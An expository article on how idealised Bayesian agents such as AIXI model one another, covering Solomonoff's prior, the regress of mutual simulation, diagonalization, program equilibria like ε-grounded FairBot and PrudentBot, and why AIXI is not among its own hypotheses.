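# How Bayesian agents with unlimited computing power model one another

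## What is a Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power?

A Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker. It starts with a prior, which is a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability. It revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and it picks the action with the highest expected payoff. "Unlimited computing power" means that there is no limit on the time or memory these steps can use. Game theorists use such agents to study whether rational players learn to predict one another, and computer scientists use them as a model of ideal learning in a field called universal artificial intelligence. Both groups study the same problem when an agent's world contains another agent of the same kind, since each agent must then predict one that is also predicting it.

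Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately ignores limits on computation to see which problems would remain without them. An agent with enough time can solve chess and Go by searching the whole game tree, but in an unknown world it would still have to learn which world it is in, because it can't work this out by calculation alone.

### Histories, strategies and environments

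At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, but lets each percept depend on the entire history. An environment may respond to something the agent did a million steps earlier, and it may contain traps that the agent can never escape.

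A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after every possible history. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, call this a "policy". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept after every history and action. The probability of any finite history is the product of the action and percept probabilities at every step.

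With several agents, the environment becomes a game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which all agents act at the same time. The game takes all their actions as input and returns a separate percept to each agent. Each agent sees only its own actions and percepts, though in many games the percepts include the other agents' moves.

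Once the other agents' strategies are fixed, the game and those strategies together behave exactly like an environment for one agent, called the agent's subjective environment. To calculate it, we weight every joint history that fits what the agent has seen by its probability. For each history, the other agents' strategies give the probability of each combination of moves, and the game determines the percepts that follow. Adding up the weighted results gives one probability for each percept. These probabilities depend on the other agents' strategies, but Wyeth and colleagues prove that they do not depend on the agent's own strategy once its past actions are fixed.

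Suppose two agents each show one side of a coin at each step, and the first earns 1 if the sides match. If the second always shows heads with probability 0.7, the first is in effect playing a slot machine with two levers, one of which pays 70% of the time and the other 30%. If the second instead repeats the first's previous choice, the first is playing a machine with memory, which pays whenever the same lever is pulled twice in a row.

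### Learning from a mixture

The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a countable class of hypotheses, meaning that one could write them in a list, possibly an endless one. Each hypothesis ν is a complete environment with a weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. To predict, the agent uses the weighted average of all of them, the mixture ξ:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts x, given the actions the agent took. After seeing x, the agent replaces the old weights with new ones by Bayes' rule:

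w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the data more probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave less. For example, an agent might start out thinking it equally likely that an opponent always shows heads and that the opponent flips a fair coin. Three heads in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second. After seeing them, the agent raises the weight of "always heads" from 1/2 to 8/9 and gives the next heads probability 17/18. If the opponent ever shows tails, the weight of "always heads" drops to zero and stays there.

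The mixture is never much worse than any hypothesis in it. The sum ξ(x) includes the term w(ν)·ν(x), so it is at least that large for every x. A predictor dominates a hypothesis if it always gives at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives. The mixture therefore dominates each hypothesis ν in it, and the fraction is the prior weight w(ν).

Dominance limits how many wrong bets the agent can make when the true hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to what actually happens. Suppose the agent always bets on the percept it finds most likely. Each wrong bet means that the mixture gave the true percept a probability of at most 1/2, so after k wrong bets it has given the true sequence a probability of at most (1/2)^k. By dominance, this probability is also at least the true hypothesis's prior weight. If that weight is one in a thousand,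 the agent can make at most nine wrong bets, however long it runs.

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayesian agent cannot learn a hypothesis that is missing from its prior, because a weight of zero stays zero under Bayes' rule whatever the evidence. Leike's guarantees therefore assume that the true environment belongs to the class the prior covers. This assumption looks mild as long as the class is very large.

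### What the agent maximises

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent discounts the future. Each step t has a discount weight γₜ, and the weights from step t onwards add up to a finite number Γₜ. The value of a strategy after a history h is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by Γₜ to keep it between 0 and 1:

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

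The most common scheme is geometric, with γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, everything 22 or more steps ahead carries less than a tenth of the total weight.

Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. In an environment ν, the value of taking action a after h is

V(ha) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ ν(e | ha) · ( γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁V(hae) )

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e and rₜ is the reward in e. Under geometric discounting this simplifies: the value now is the expectation of (1 − γ) times the next reward plus γ times the value of whatever follows. An optimal strategy takes an action with the highest value after every history. One always exists here, because rewards are bounded and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

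A Bayesian agent does not know ν, so it maximises value in the mixture ξ. A fixed strategy's value in ξ is the average of its values under the separate hypotheses, using their current weights. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore have the highest value if its outcome would show which hypothesis is right early enough for the agent to benefit from knowing. But if the agent wrongly believes an experiment is too risky, it will not run it and may never discover the mistake.

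### Programs, coin flips and levels of computability

So far the hypotheses could be any functions. Theorists use programs as hypotheses to get a countable class that still contains nearly everything one can describe. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program, a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine, given its description. Some machines halt with an output and others run forever, and no program can determine in every case which will happen.

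To produce probabilities, the machine gets an extra tape of random bits. It reads the history and some of these bits, then prints an action. The probability of an action is the probability of drawing bits that lead to it. A machine that prints an action with probability 1 after every history defines a strategy. Some machines don't always print an action. For example, a machine that prints "heads" if its first bit is 1 and loops forever if it is 0 gives heads probability 1/2 and tails probability 0, so the probabilities sum to only 1/2. A distribution whose probabilities can sum to less than 1 is called a semimeasure.

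With unlimited computing power, it doesn't matter how long a calculation takes, but it still matters whether the calculation ever reaches an answer, which is a matter of degree.

A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested precision, such as π. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce guesses that never decrease and converge to it. For example, the function that is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest is lower semicomputable, because one can guess 0, run the program, and raise the guess to 1 if it halts. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to it, even if the program can't show how close they are. The quotient of two lower semicomputable numbers is a typical example, since the guesses for the numerator and denominator both rise, so the guesses for the quotient can rise or fall.

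A lower semicomputable distribution is also computable if its probabilities add up to exactly 1. Suppose a program can approach the chances of heads and tails from below, and the two add up to 1. Subtracting a lower bound on tails from 1 then gives an upper bound on heads, and vice versa. The upper and lower bounds converge, so both chances are computable. If the machine may fail to halt, the chances can add up to less than 1, and the upper bounds may not converge to the true values.

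### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable hypothesis at once. Feed a universal machine with coin flips in place of a program and watch what it prints. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, each cut off at the point where x is complete, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, so simple explanations get more weight, but every explanation that fits the data still counts. One can also write M as a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, in which the weight of each shrinks exponentially with the length of its shortest description, so M dominates all of them. By the halving argument above, if a program of 1,000 bits generates an infinite sequence, a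 predictor that uses M will make at most 1,000 mistakes on it.

M is lower semicomputable because we can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. Predictions are harder to compute because the probability that y comes next, given x, is M(xy)/M(x), a quotient of two lower semicomputable quantities. Leike proves that this quotient is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

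Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000. Each program receives the agent's actions on a separate tape and outputs percepts. AIXI gives every program p that reproduces its percepts so far a weight of 2^(−|p|), and takes the action with the highest value in the resulting mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence because no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with weights from Solomonoff's prior.

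That last condition matters because the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and Leike constructs choices under which AIXI keeps following a bad strategy for as long as that strategy earns some reward. So AIXI is best only relative to its prior. It is also incomputable, which matters more than its dependence on the prior when agents must model one another.

### Best responses in two games

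An agent's best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other agents' given strategies. In the terms above, it is an optimal strategy in the agent's subjective environment. An ε-best response has an expected payoff within ε of the highest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each is an ε-best response.

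The coin game above is matching pennies. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. In each cell the first agent's payoff comes first.

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium of a single round, both agents flip fair coins and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. If the second agent showed heads with a probability above 1/2, the first agent's only best response would be heads, but then the second would do better with tails. The same reasoning rules out any other departure from 1/2. In equilibrium, neither agent has a positive reason to flip the coin, since every strategy earns the same against a fair coin. If the second agent shows heads with probability 0.51, a fair coin is still a 0.01-best response for the first.

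In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent either cooperates or defects.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other does: 5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if not. In a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had. (Dividing all payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1 and changes no best response.)

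When the game is repeated, cooperation can be a best response because strategies can depend on the history. Suppose the second agent cooperates until the first defects, and then defects forever. Steady cooperation earns the first agent 3 per round. Defecting immediately earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Under geometric discounting, this averages 5(1 − γ) + γ, or 5 − 4γ, per round. Cooperation is therefore a best response whenever γ is at least 1/2, and two agents who both use the second agent's strategy are then in equilibrium.

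In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, but this doesn't explain how the agents would come to play them. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian agent to play its part in an equilibrium when its strategy is private. A Bayesian agent acts on its beliefs, including what it has learned about its opponent. For example, a player who has seen an opponent in rock, paper, scissors choose rock most of the time may well choose paper, whereas classical game theory prescribes choosing each option with equal probability.

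Now suppose both agents in matching pennies are Bayesian. The first agent's best response depends on its subjective environment, which includes the second agent's strategy. The second agent derives that strategy from its beliefs about what the first will do, so a correct hypothesis about the second agent has to describe it as acting on beliefs about the first. The same is true with the agents swapped. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI lies outside its own class of hypotheses, so it cannot consider that it might be facing another AIXI. Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the other agent's actual strategy. The problem is to find priors that meet this condition when each agent plays a best response to its own mixture.

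## What happens when two agents simulate each other?

The most direct way to predict another agent is to follow its reasoning to its conclusion, but this goes wrong when the other agent does the same. In 1935 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, illustrated the problem with a chase involving Sherlock Holmes. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) reproduces the passage.

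Holmes takes a train from London to Dover with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. He expects Moriarty to take a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at the only intermediate station. A cleverer Moriarty would foresee this and go there too. A still cleverer Holmes would then stay on to Dover, and Moriarty would have to go to Dover, which is where the reasoning began. The chain repeats every four steps, so more cleverness never settles where either man should go. Morgenstern thought that only an "arbitrary act" could break the chain, and concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

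Uneasy Money rejects that conclusion. Moriarty wants to end up where Holmes is, and Holmes wants to avoid him, so they are playing matching pennies. A single round of that game has an equilibrium only if they can randomise. Without an equilibrium, their forecasts can't both be correct. On this view, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium, and Morgenstern mistook it for a cause. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how an agent can arrive at its forecast.

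### Two programs that run each other

Replace Holmes and Moriarty with two programs, A and B. Each receives the other's source code and has unlimited time and memory. Each follows the same recipe: run the other program to find out what it will do, then choose the best reply. Starting A sets off the following calls:

1. A runs B, to see what B chooses.
2. The simulated B runs A, to see what A chooses.
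3. The A inside that simulation runs B.
4. The B inside that one runs A, and so on.

If A and B each choose only after fully simulating the other, neither ever chooses. Suppose A halts after n steps. Those steps include a complete run of B, which includes a complete run of A. But the inner run of A also takes n steps, and the outer run does other work as well, so it must take more than n steps, which is a contradiction. So A never halts, and by the same argument neither does B.

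Unlimited computing power doesn't help when two programs simulate each other, because it allows any finite number of steps and this calculation has no last step. The problem comes from the mutual simulation, not from the programs having each other's code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, note that a standard theorem of computability theory lets one write two programs that each have access to the other's source. If only A simulates, and B halts without using A's code, A gets its answer.

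### Doing the opposite of the prediction

Fallenstein and colleagues show that in matching pennies, no method of predicting the other agent's choice can work for both sides, even one that doesn't run the other agent's program. One agent, the matcher, wins when the coins agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins when they differ. Both are deterministic programs, so each shows either heads or tails with certainty. Suppose that both predict correctly and play best responses. The matcher shows whatever it predicts, so the coins agree. The mismatcher shows the opposite of what it predicts, so the coins differ. The coins can't both agree and differ, so at least one agent must predict wrongly or fail to play a best response.

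This argument is a case of diagonalization, which means building a machine that looks up the prediction about itself and does something else. It also works against any single program P that someone offers as a universal predictor. Write a program D that runs P on D's own code and then does the opposite of what P predicts. If P halts with a prediction, the prediction is wrong. If P never halts, it has made no prediction. (A similar machine can put a liar's question to an oracle.)

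Predicting probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers an arbitrary rule that forecasts an opponent's next move, Left or Right, from the history so far. Suppose the opponent plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most 1/2, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round. A forecast of 50% would be correct for an opponent that flips a fair coin, but the history determines this opponent's move.

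### Binmore's perfectly rational machine

Game theorists often assume that both players are rational and reason alike. In *Modeling Rational Players*, the economist Ken Binmore (1987) wanted a rational player to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit them when they play badly. Otherwise the player would be like a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly.

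Binmore modelled the players as Turing machines and let them exchange their Gödel numbers before the game. A machine's Gödel number encodes its entire program, so each machine has a full description of the other. A perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict its opponent perfectly. It could do this as an onlooker by running the opponent's program, but not while also playing the game. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, trace this conclusion to the infinite regress that starts when each machine tries to simulate the other's reasoning.

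The regress shows only that one method fails. Binmore needs the stronger result that no perfectly rational machine exists, which diagonalization proves for matching pennies but not for every game. Suppose two players both win if their coins agree, and the rules assign heads to any machine that never halts. A machine that runs its opponent and copies the result is then perfectly rational despite the regress, because it plays a best response to every possible opponent. If the opponent halts, the machine matches it. If the opponent never halts, neither does the machine, and the rules give both of them heads.

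The prisoner's dilemma looks even easier if the opponent's action is held fixed, because defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever that action is. But an opponent that has read the machine's code may choose its action based on whether the code defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that Binmore thought cooperation was irrational even then. Other theorists treated the exchange of programs as a new game and asked which programs players should choose.

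### Stopping at random

In a program game, the players choose programs, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but the best-known example, from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

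This program never has to predict anything, so it avoids the regress, but it is fragile. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that one extra space is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. Rewording one of them as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" has the same effect. Two people who write their programs separately would have to agree on the exact text. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written, but would then have to predict that behavior.

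Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to do this by simulation. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. (Here ε is the chance of stopping at each level. It has nothing to do with the ε in "ε-best response".)

When two copies of the program play each other, each run either cooperates at once, with probability ε, or starts another run. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so both players cooperate. The chain has 1/ε runs on average, including the first, or 20 when ε = 0.05.

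ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that always defects only when FairBot stops immediately. At ε = 0.05, the defector gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.95, which averages 1.2, whereas it would have got 3 by cooperating. A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the calculation longer. At ε = 0.01, a defector gets 1.04 on average, and the average chain has 100 runs.

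Partial defection doesn't help either when ε is at most 1/3. If a program cooperates with probability c against FairBot, FairBot cooperates with probability f = ε + (1 − ε)c. The program's expected payoff is 1 + 4f − c − cf, which for such ε increases with c up to c = 1, so two copies of FairBot are in program equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each run around it to the next round. The players choose only once, but the nested runs serve as earlier rounds, so if a program defects in one run, its opponent responds by defecting in the next.

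Stopping at random also resolves an ambiguity in the rule "cooperate if the other would." Glass (2026) observes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that when two agents both follow this rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and that unwinding the rules a finite number of times doesn't select between them. In ε-grounded FairBot, the programmer selects the outcome by choosing what the program does when it stops. If it defected on stopping, two copies would always defect.

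### Random stopping in matching pennies

When the matcher and the mismatcher use the same trick, each shows heads if it stops. If the matcher doesn't stop, it simulates the mismatcher and shows the same side as the simulation. If the mismatcher doesn't stop, it simulates the matcher and shows the opposite side. Each nested simulation draws fresh random bits, so a simulated agent may stop at a different point from the real one.

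Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and q the probability that the mismatcher does. The rules give two equations:

p = ε + (1 − ε)q

q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p)

Putting the second into the first gives

p = 1/(1 + (1 − ε)²)

At ε = 0.1, the matcher shows heads with probability 0.552 and the mismatcher with probability 0.503. As ε shrinks, both probabilities approach one half, their value in the game's equilibrium.

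Holmes and Moriarty's circular reasoning explains the result. The matcher shows heads if it stops immediately or if the chain stops one level down, tails if the chain stops two or three levels down, heads again at four or five, and so on in a cycle of four. When ε is small, the chain is about equally likely to stop at each point of the cycle. Morgenstern's arbitrary act is now a random event, and the action the agents take when it happens no longer matters much.

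Even so, the agents are not playing best responses. A best response depends on the probability of the other agent's action, and a single simulated run gives only one sample of that action. The mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.503, so the matcher should show heads every time, but it does so only 55.2% of the time. The mismatcher should always show tails, which would win 55.2% of rounds against the matcher's present behaviour, rather than the 50.0% it wins now.

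In a program game, a mismatcher that switched to always showing tails would change the matcher's behaviour, because the matcher runs its code and would usually show tails too. But the mismatcher could do slightly better by replacing its original rule with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.472. It would then win about 50.1% of rounds instead of 49.97%. So the original rule isn't a best response among programs either, though the shortfall is tiny and disappears as ε shrinks.

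The agents can't compute the limit itself, because neither program halts at ε = 0. They also can't get a better estimate by running each other more often. If every run that doesn't stop starts two more, the average number started per run is 2(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, this average is above 1, so the number of runs tends to grow from one level to the next. The chance that the whole calculation finishes is then only ε/(1 − ε), or one in nine at ε = 0.1.

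A designer could have each program flip a fair coin when it stops, so that each shows heads exactly half the time. But the designer would have to solve the game first and write the answer into the programs.

### Searching for proofs

A program can also reason about the other without running it. In the version that Barasz and colleagues study, FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

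When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other does. Both end up cooperating, although this looks like the regress again and both defecting seems just as consistent. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "there is a proof of P". By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove that □P implies P, then they prove P itself.

Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first". The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, runs as follows:

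1. By the programs' definitions, □B implies A, and □A implies B.
2. So if there are proofs of both A and B, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each.
4. So □(A and B) implies (A and B).
5. The axioms prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem they prove "A and B".

Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the remaining assumption that the axioms prove only truths, which is needed to conclude from a proof of cooperation that the programs actually cooperate. Unlike the program that compares texts, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. An ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based one also cooperate with each other.

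FairBot cooperates here because its programmer made it cooperate if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defect otherwise. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, would defect against each other by the same argument. As with random stopping, the programmer's choice of rule determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs.

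A real program also needs a limit on its search, because if there is no proof, an unlimited search never ends, even with unlimited computing power. Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length N, which works if N is large enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits.

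FairBot still isn't a best response to every program. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 3, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. This second proof may use the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs the axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because FairBot would cooperate if Peano arithmetic proved the falsehood that this program cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

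But Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which any such program is optimal. For example, one possible opponent cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. FairBot gets 3 against this opponent, while PrudentBot gets 1.

Proof search doesn't get around diagonalization either. Suppose the matcher shows heads if it can prove that the mismatcher will, and otherwise tails. The mismatcher shows tails if it can prove that the matcher will show heads, and otherwise heads. If there were a proof that the mismatcher shows heads, the matcher would show heads. That would also be provable from the axioms, so the mismatcher would find the proof and show tails, contradicting the original proof. So there is no such proof, and the matcher shows tails. The mismatcher finds no proof that the matcher will show heads, so it shows heads. The matcher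 loses because it can't prove from its axioms that the mismatcher will show heads, even though this is true.

### Larger groups and shared coin flips

Proving anything about a large and opaque program can be hopeless in practice, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives as a reason to prefer simulation. Tournaments have shown this difficulty. Glass recounts that in an open 2013 contest where programs received each other's source code, attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

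Simulation is harder with more than two players. If each of three programs runs both of the others, the number of runs grows exponentially, just as it does when two programs run each other twice. Simulating one randomly chosen player keeps the number down but can hide who started a conflict. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has to punish whichever of the other two defects. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may only have been punishing player 3.

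One solution is to let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulated programs run as if at an earlier step, and they have no information that would distinguish the simulation from a real run. Because all the programs read the same numbers, the depth of nesting can't exceed the original count. A program can then base its action on a whole simulated history, whereas ε-grounded FairBot uses only one earlier move.

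Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can achieve, in equilibrium, any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. They also prove that simulation without the shared sequence can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Exactly how much it can achieve was an open question when they wrote.

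Kovarik (2024) reached a related result for agents that watch a simulation together before they act. The simulation contains further simulations, each with a small chance of failing, so the nesting ends. This setup is strategically equivalent to playing the original game infinitely many times, so results about repeated games apply directly.

Glass's own tournament, in 2026, used strategies written in plain English instead of programs, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided what each strategy would do against another. One of the nine strategies was to share money with the other player if and only if that player would share too. The model ruled that this strategy shares with a copy of itself. The rule doesn't determine this, so the model in effect chose the cooperative outcome, as a programmer does by deciding what FairBot does when it stops simulating.

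### When the other program is unknown

All of these programs depend on reading the opponent's code, which a Bayesian agent usually can't do. The players that Wyeth and colleagues consider know only that the other strategies belong to some large class, and have to infer the rest from play.

Such an agent could try to simulate every program in its prior and weight the results. Suppose its opponent is an agent of the same kind. If the prior contains a correct hypothesis about the opponent, running that hypothesis means running every program in the opponent's prior, one of which should describe the first agent. The infinite regress returns, and because each run now starts many others, a small chance of stopping is no longer enough to end it. The agent could keep the calculation finite by running only one hypothesis, drawn at random. That would give it one sampled action, as in matching pennies,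 but it needs the probability of each action under the whole mixture.

Proofs don't tell an agent which program it is facing either, though it may be able to prove what some of the programs in its prior would do. Two FairBots cooperate, by Löb's theorem, because each one's definition refers to the other's actual code. An agent that knows its opponent only from its moves has no such code to refer to. It also can't make the threat that keeps cooperation stable in a program game. FairBot can answer a defection in the same round because it has read the program that is about to defect. An agent without the code finds out only afterwards, which is too late in a single-round game.

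## Does more computing power solve the problem?

If no ordinary program can calculate the mixture that a Bayesian agent needs, giving the agent a stronger machine helps against opponents that lack one. But the aim is for two agents of the same kind to predict each other, so the opponent gets the stronger machine too, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

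If the forecaster is a program, Nachbar's opponent, which never makes the move that the forecast favours, can be a program too. Suppose P is any computable predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s. At each step, the opponent calculates P's probability of a 1, given the bits so far, to within 0.01. It writes 0 if the result is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. P therefore gives every bit of the resulting sequence z a probability of at most 0.51. The margin is needed because a program that can only approximate a number can't always tell whether it is exactly 1/2. If P predicts a single bit at each step instead of giving a probability, the opponent writes the other bit, and P is wrong every time.

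The sequence z is computable, and its program is only a few lines longer than P's. Suppose P dominates every computable sequence. Then there is a fixed w above zero such that P gives the first n bits of z a probability of at least w, for every n. But that probability is also at most 0.51ⁿ, which eventually falls below any such w. If w is one in a million, this happens at 21 bits. So no computable predictor dominates all computable sequences.

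The argument barely depends on computability. Take any class of hypotheses that contains every sequence a simple program can generate from a member's predictions. If the mixture over the class were itself a member, the class would also contain the sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the mixture gives the lowest probability. Because the mixture gives every member positive weight, its probability for this sequence would stay above a positive constant. But that probability would also shrink to zero, which is a contradiction. The mixture, which is the ideal predictor for the class, therefore lies outside it.

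The statistician Philip Dawid observed in 1985 that a Bayesian's prediction rule is more complicated than the processes the Bayesian considers possible. Suppose a player thinks its opponent is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Each coin's flips are independent, but the player's predictions depend on past flips: it gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and, after one head, 0.82 on the second. If two players each believe this about the other and act on what they learn, their actions also depend on the past, so both are wrong about what kind of opponent they face.

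In a prior this small, one can add the missing rule, which is the mixture of the two coins, as a third hypothesis. This doesn't change the predictions if the two coins keep equal weights. The repair fails once the class of hypotheses also contains programs that look up a prediction and do the opposite.

### Why Solomonoff's prior includes defective hypotheses

The natural class for an agent with unlimited computing power seems to be all computable measures, meaning computable distributions whose probabilities add up to 1. There are only countably many of them, but no program can list them, as Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*.

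Suppose a program could list exactly the computable measures. Give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their mixture would be computable, because the measures after the first n contribute at most 2⁻ⁿ. The list would include the fair coin, so the mixture would give every finite string a positive probability, and its predictions would be computable too. They would then keep failing on some computable sequence z. But the measure that gives z probability 1 is computable, so it would be on the list. The mixture would therefore dominate it and eventually predict z well, which is a contradiction.

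Although it is easy to list all programs, it is hard to leave out those that stop giving probabilities at some point, because this requires checking that a program halts on infinitely many inputs.

Solomonoff's prior M keeps the defective programs, because a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. M is itself one of them and dominates the rest. This is consistent with the argument above, because a program would have to compute M's predictions to go against them, and they are not computable.

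M's predictions are not even lower semicomputable. Leike gives a short proof, which he credits to Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. Then a program could write a sequence in stages. At each stage it searches for a continuation after which M gives 0 a probability above 1/2, writes that continuation, and then adds a 1. The search always succeeds, because after enough 0s in a row M gives another 0 a high probability. The program can detect this because its lower bound eventually passes 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, so M must eventually give each next bit a probability near 1. But M gives the 1 at the end of every stage a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction. M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable.

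Removing the defective programs can make the prior even harder to compute. Leike also studies a version of the prior that counts only programs whose output never ends, and proves that for some universal machines it isn't even limit-computable. An ordinary machine can't approximate anything that isn't limit-computable, so Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit-computable.

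### AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's strategy. Another program could then serve as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. The rest of the proof follows what happens to AIXI in this environment:

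1. The environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight w above zero.
2. The environment is deterministic and fits everything AIXI sees, so its weight never falls below w.
3. AIXI gets 0 at every step and learns to expect this, so the value it expects from its own strategy eventually drops below w.
4. A deviation would earn 1 forever in this environment, so its value in the mixture is at least w.
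5. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so it would deviate from its own strategy, which is a contradiction.

The proof carries over to matching pennies with geometric discounting. If a program could calculate how AIXI plays as the matcher, another program could run it and always show the opposite side. AIXI would learn to expect no reward, even though a single deviation would be worth at least w(1 − γ). So AIXI's play is incomputable, and a second AIXI playing against it has no correct hypothesis about how it plays. The semimeasures in the prior don't help. AIXI always makes a move, so the probabilities of its moves add up to 1, and any lower semicomputable distribution with that property is computable.

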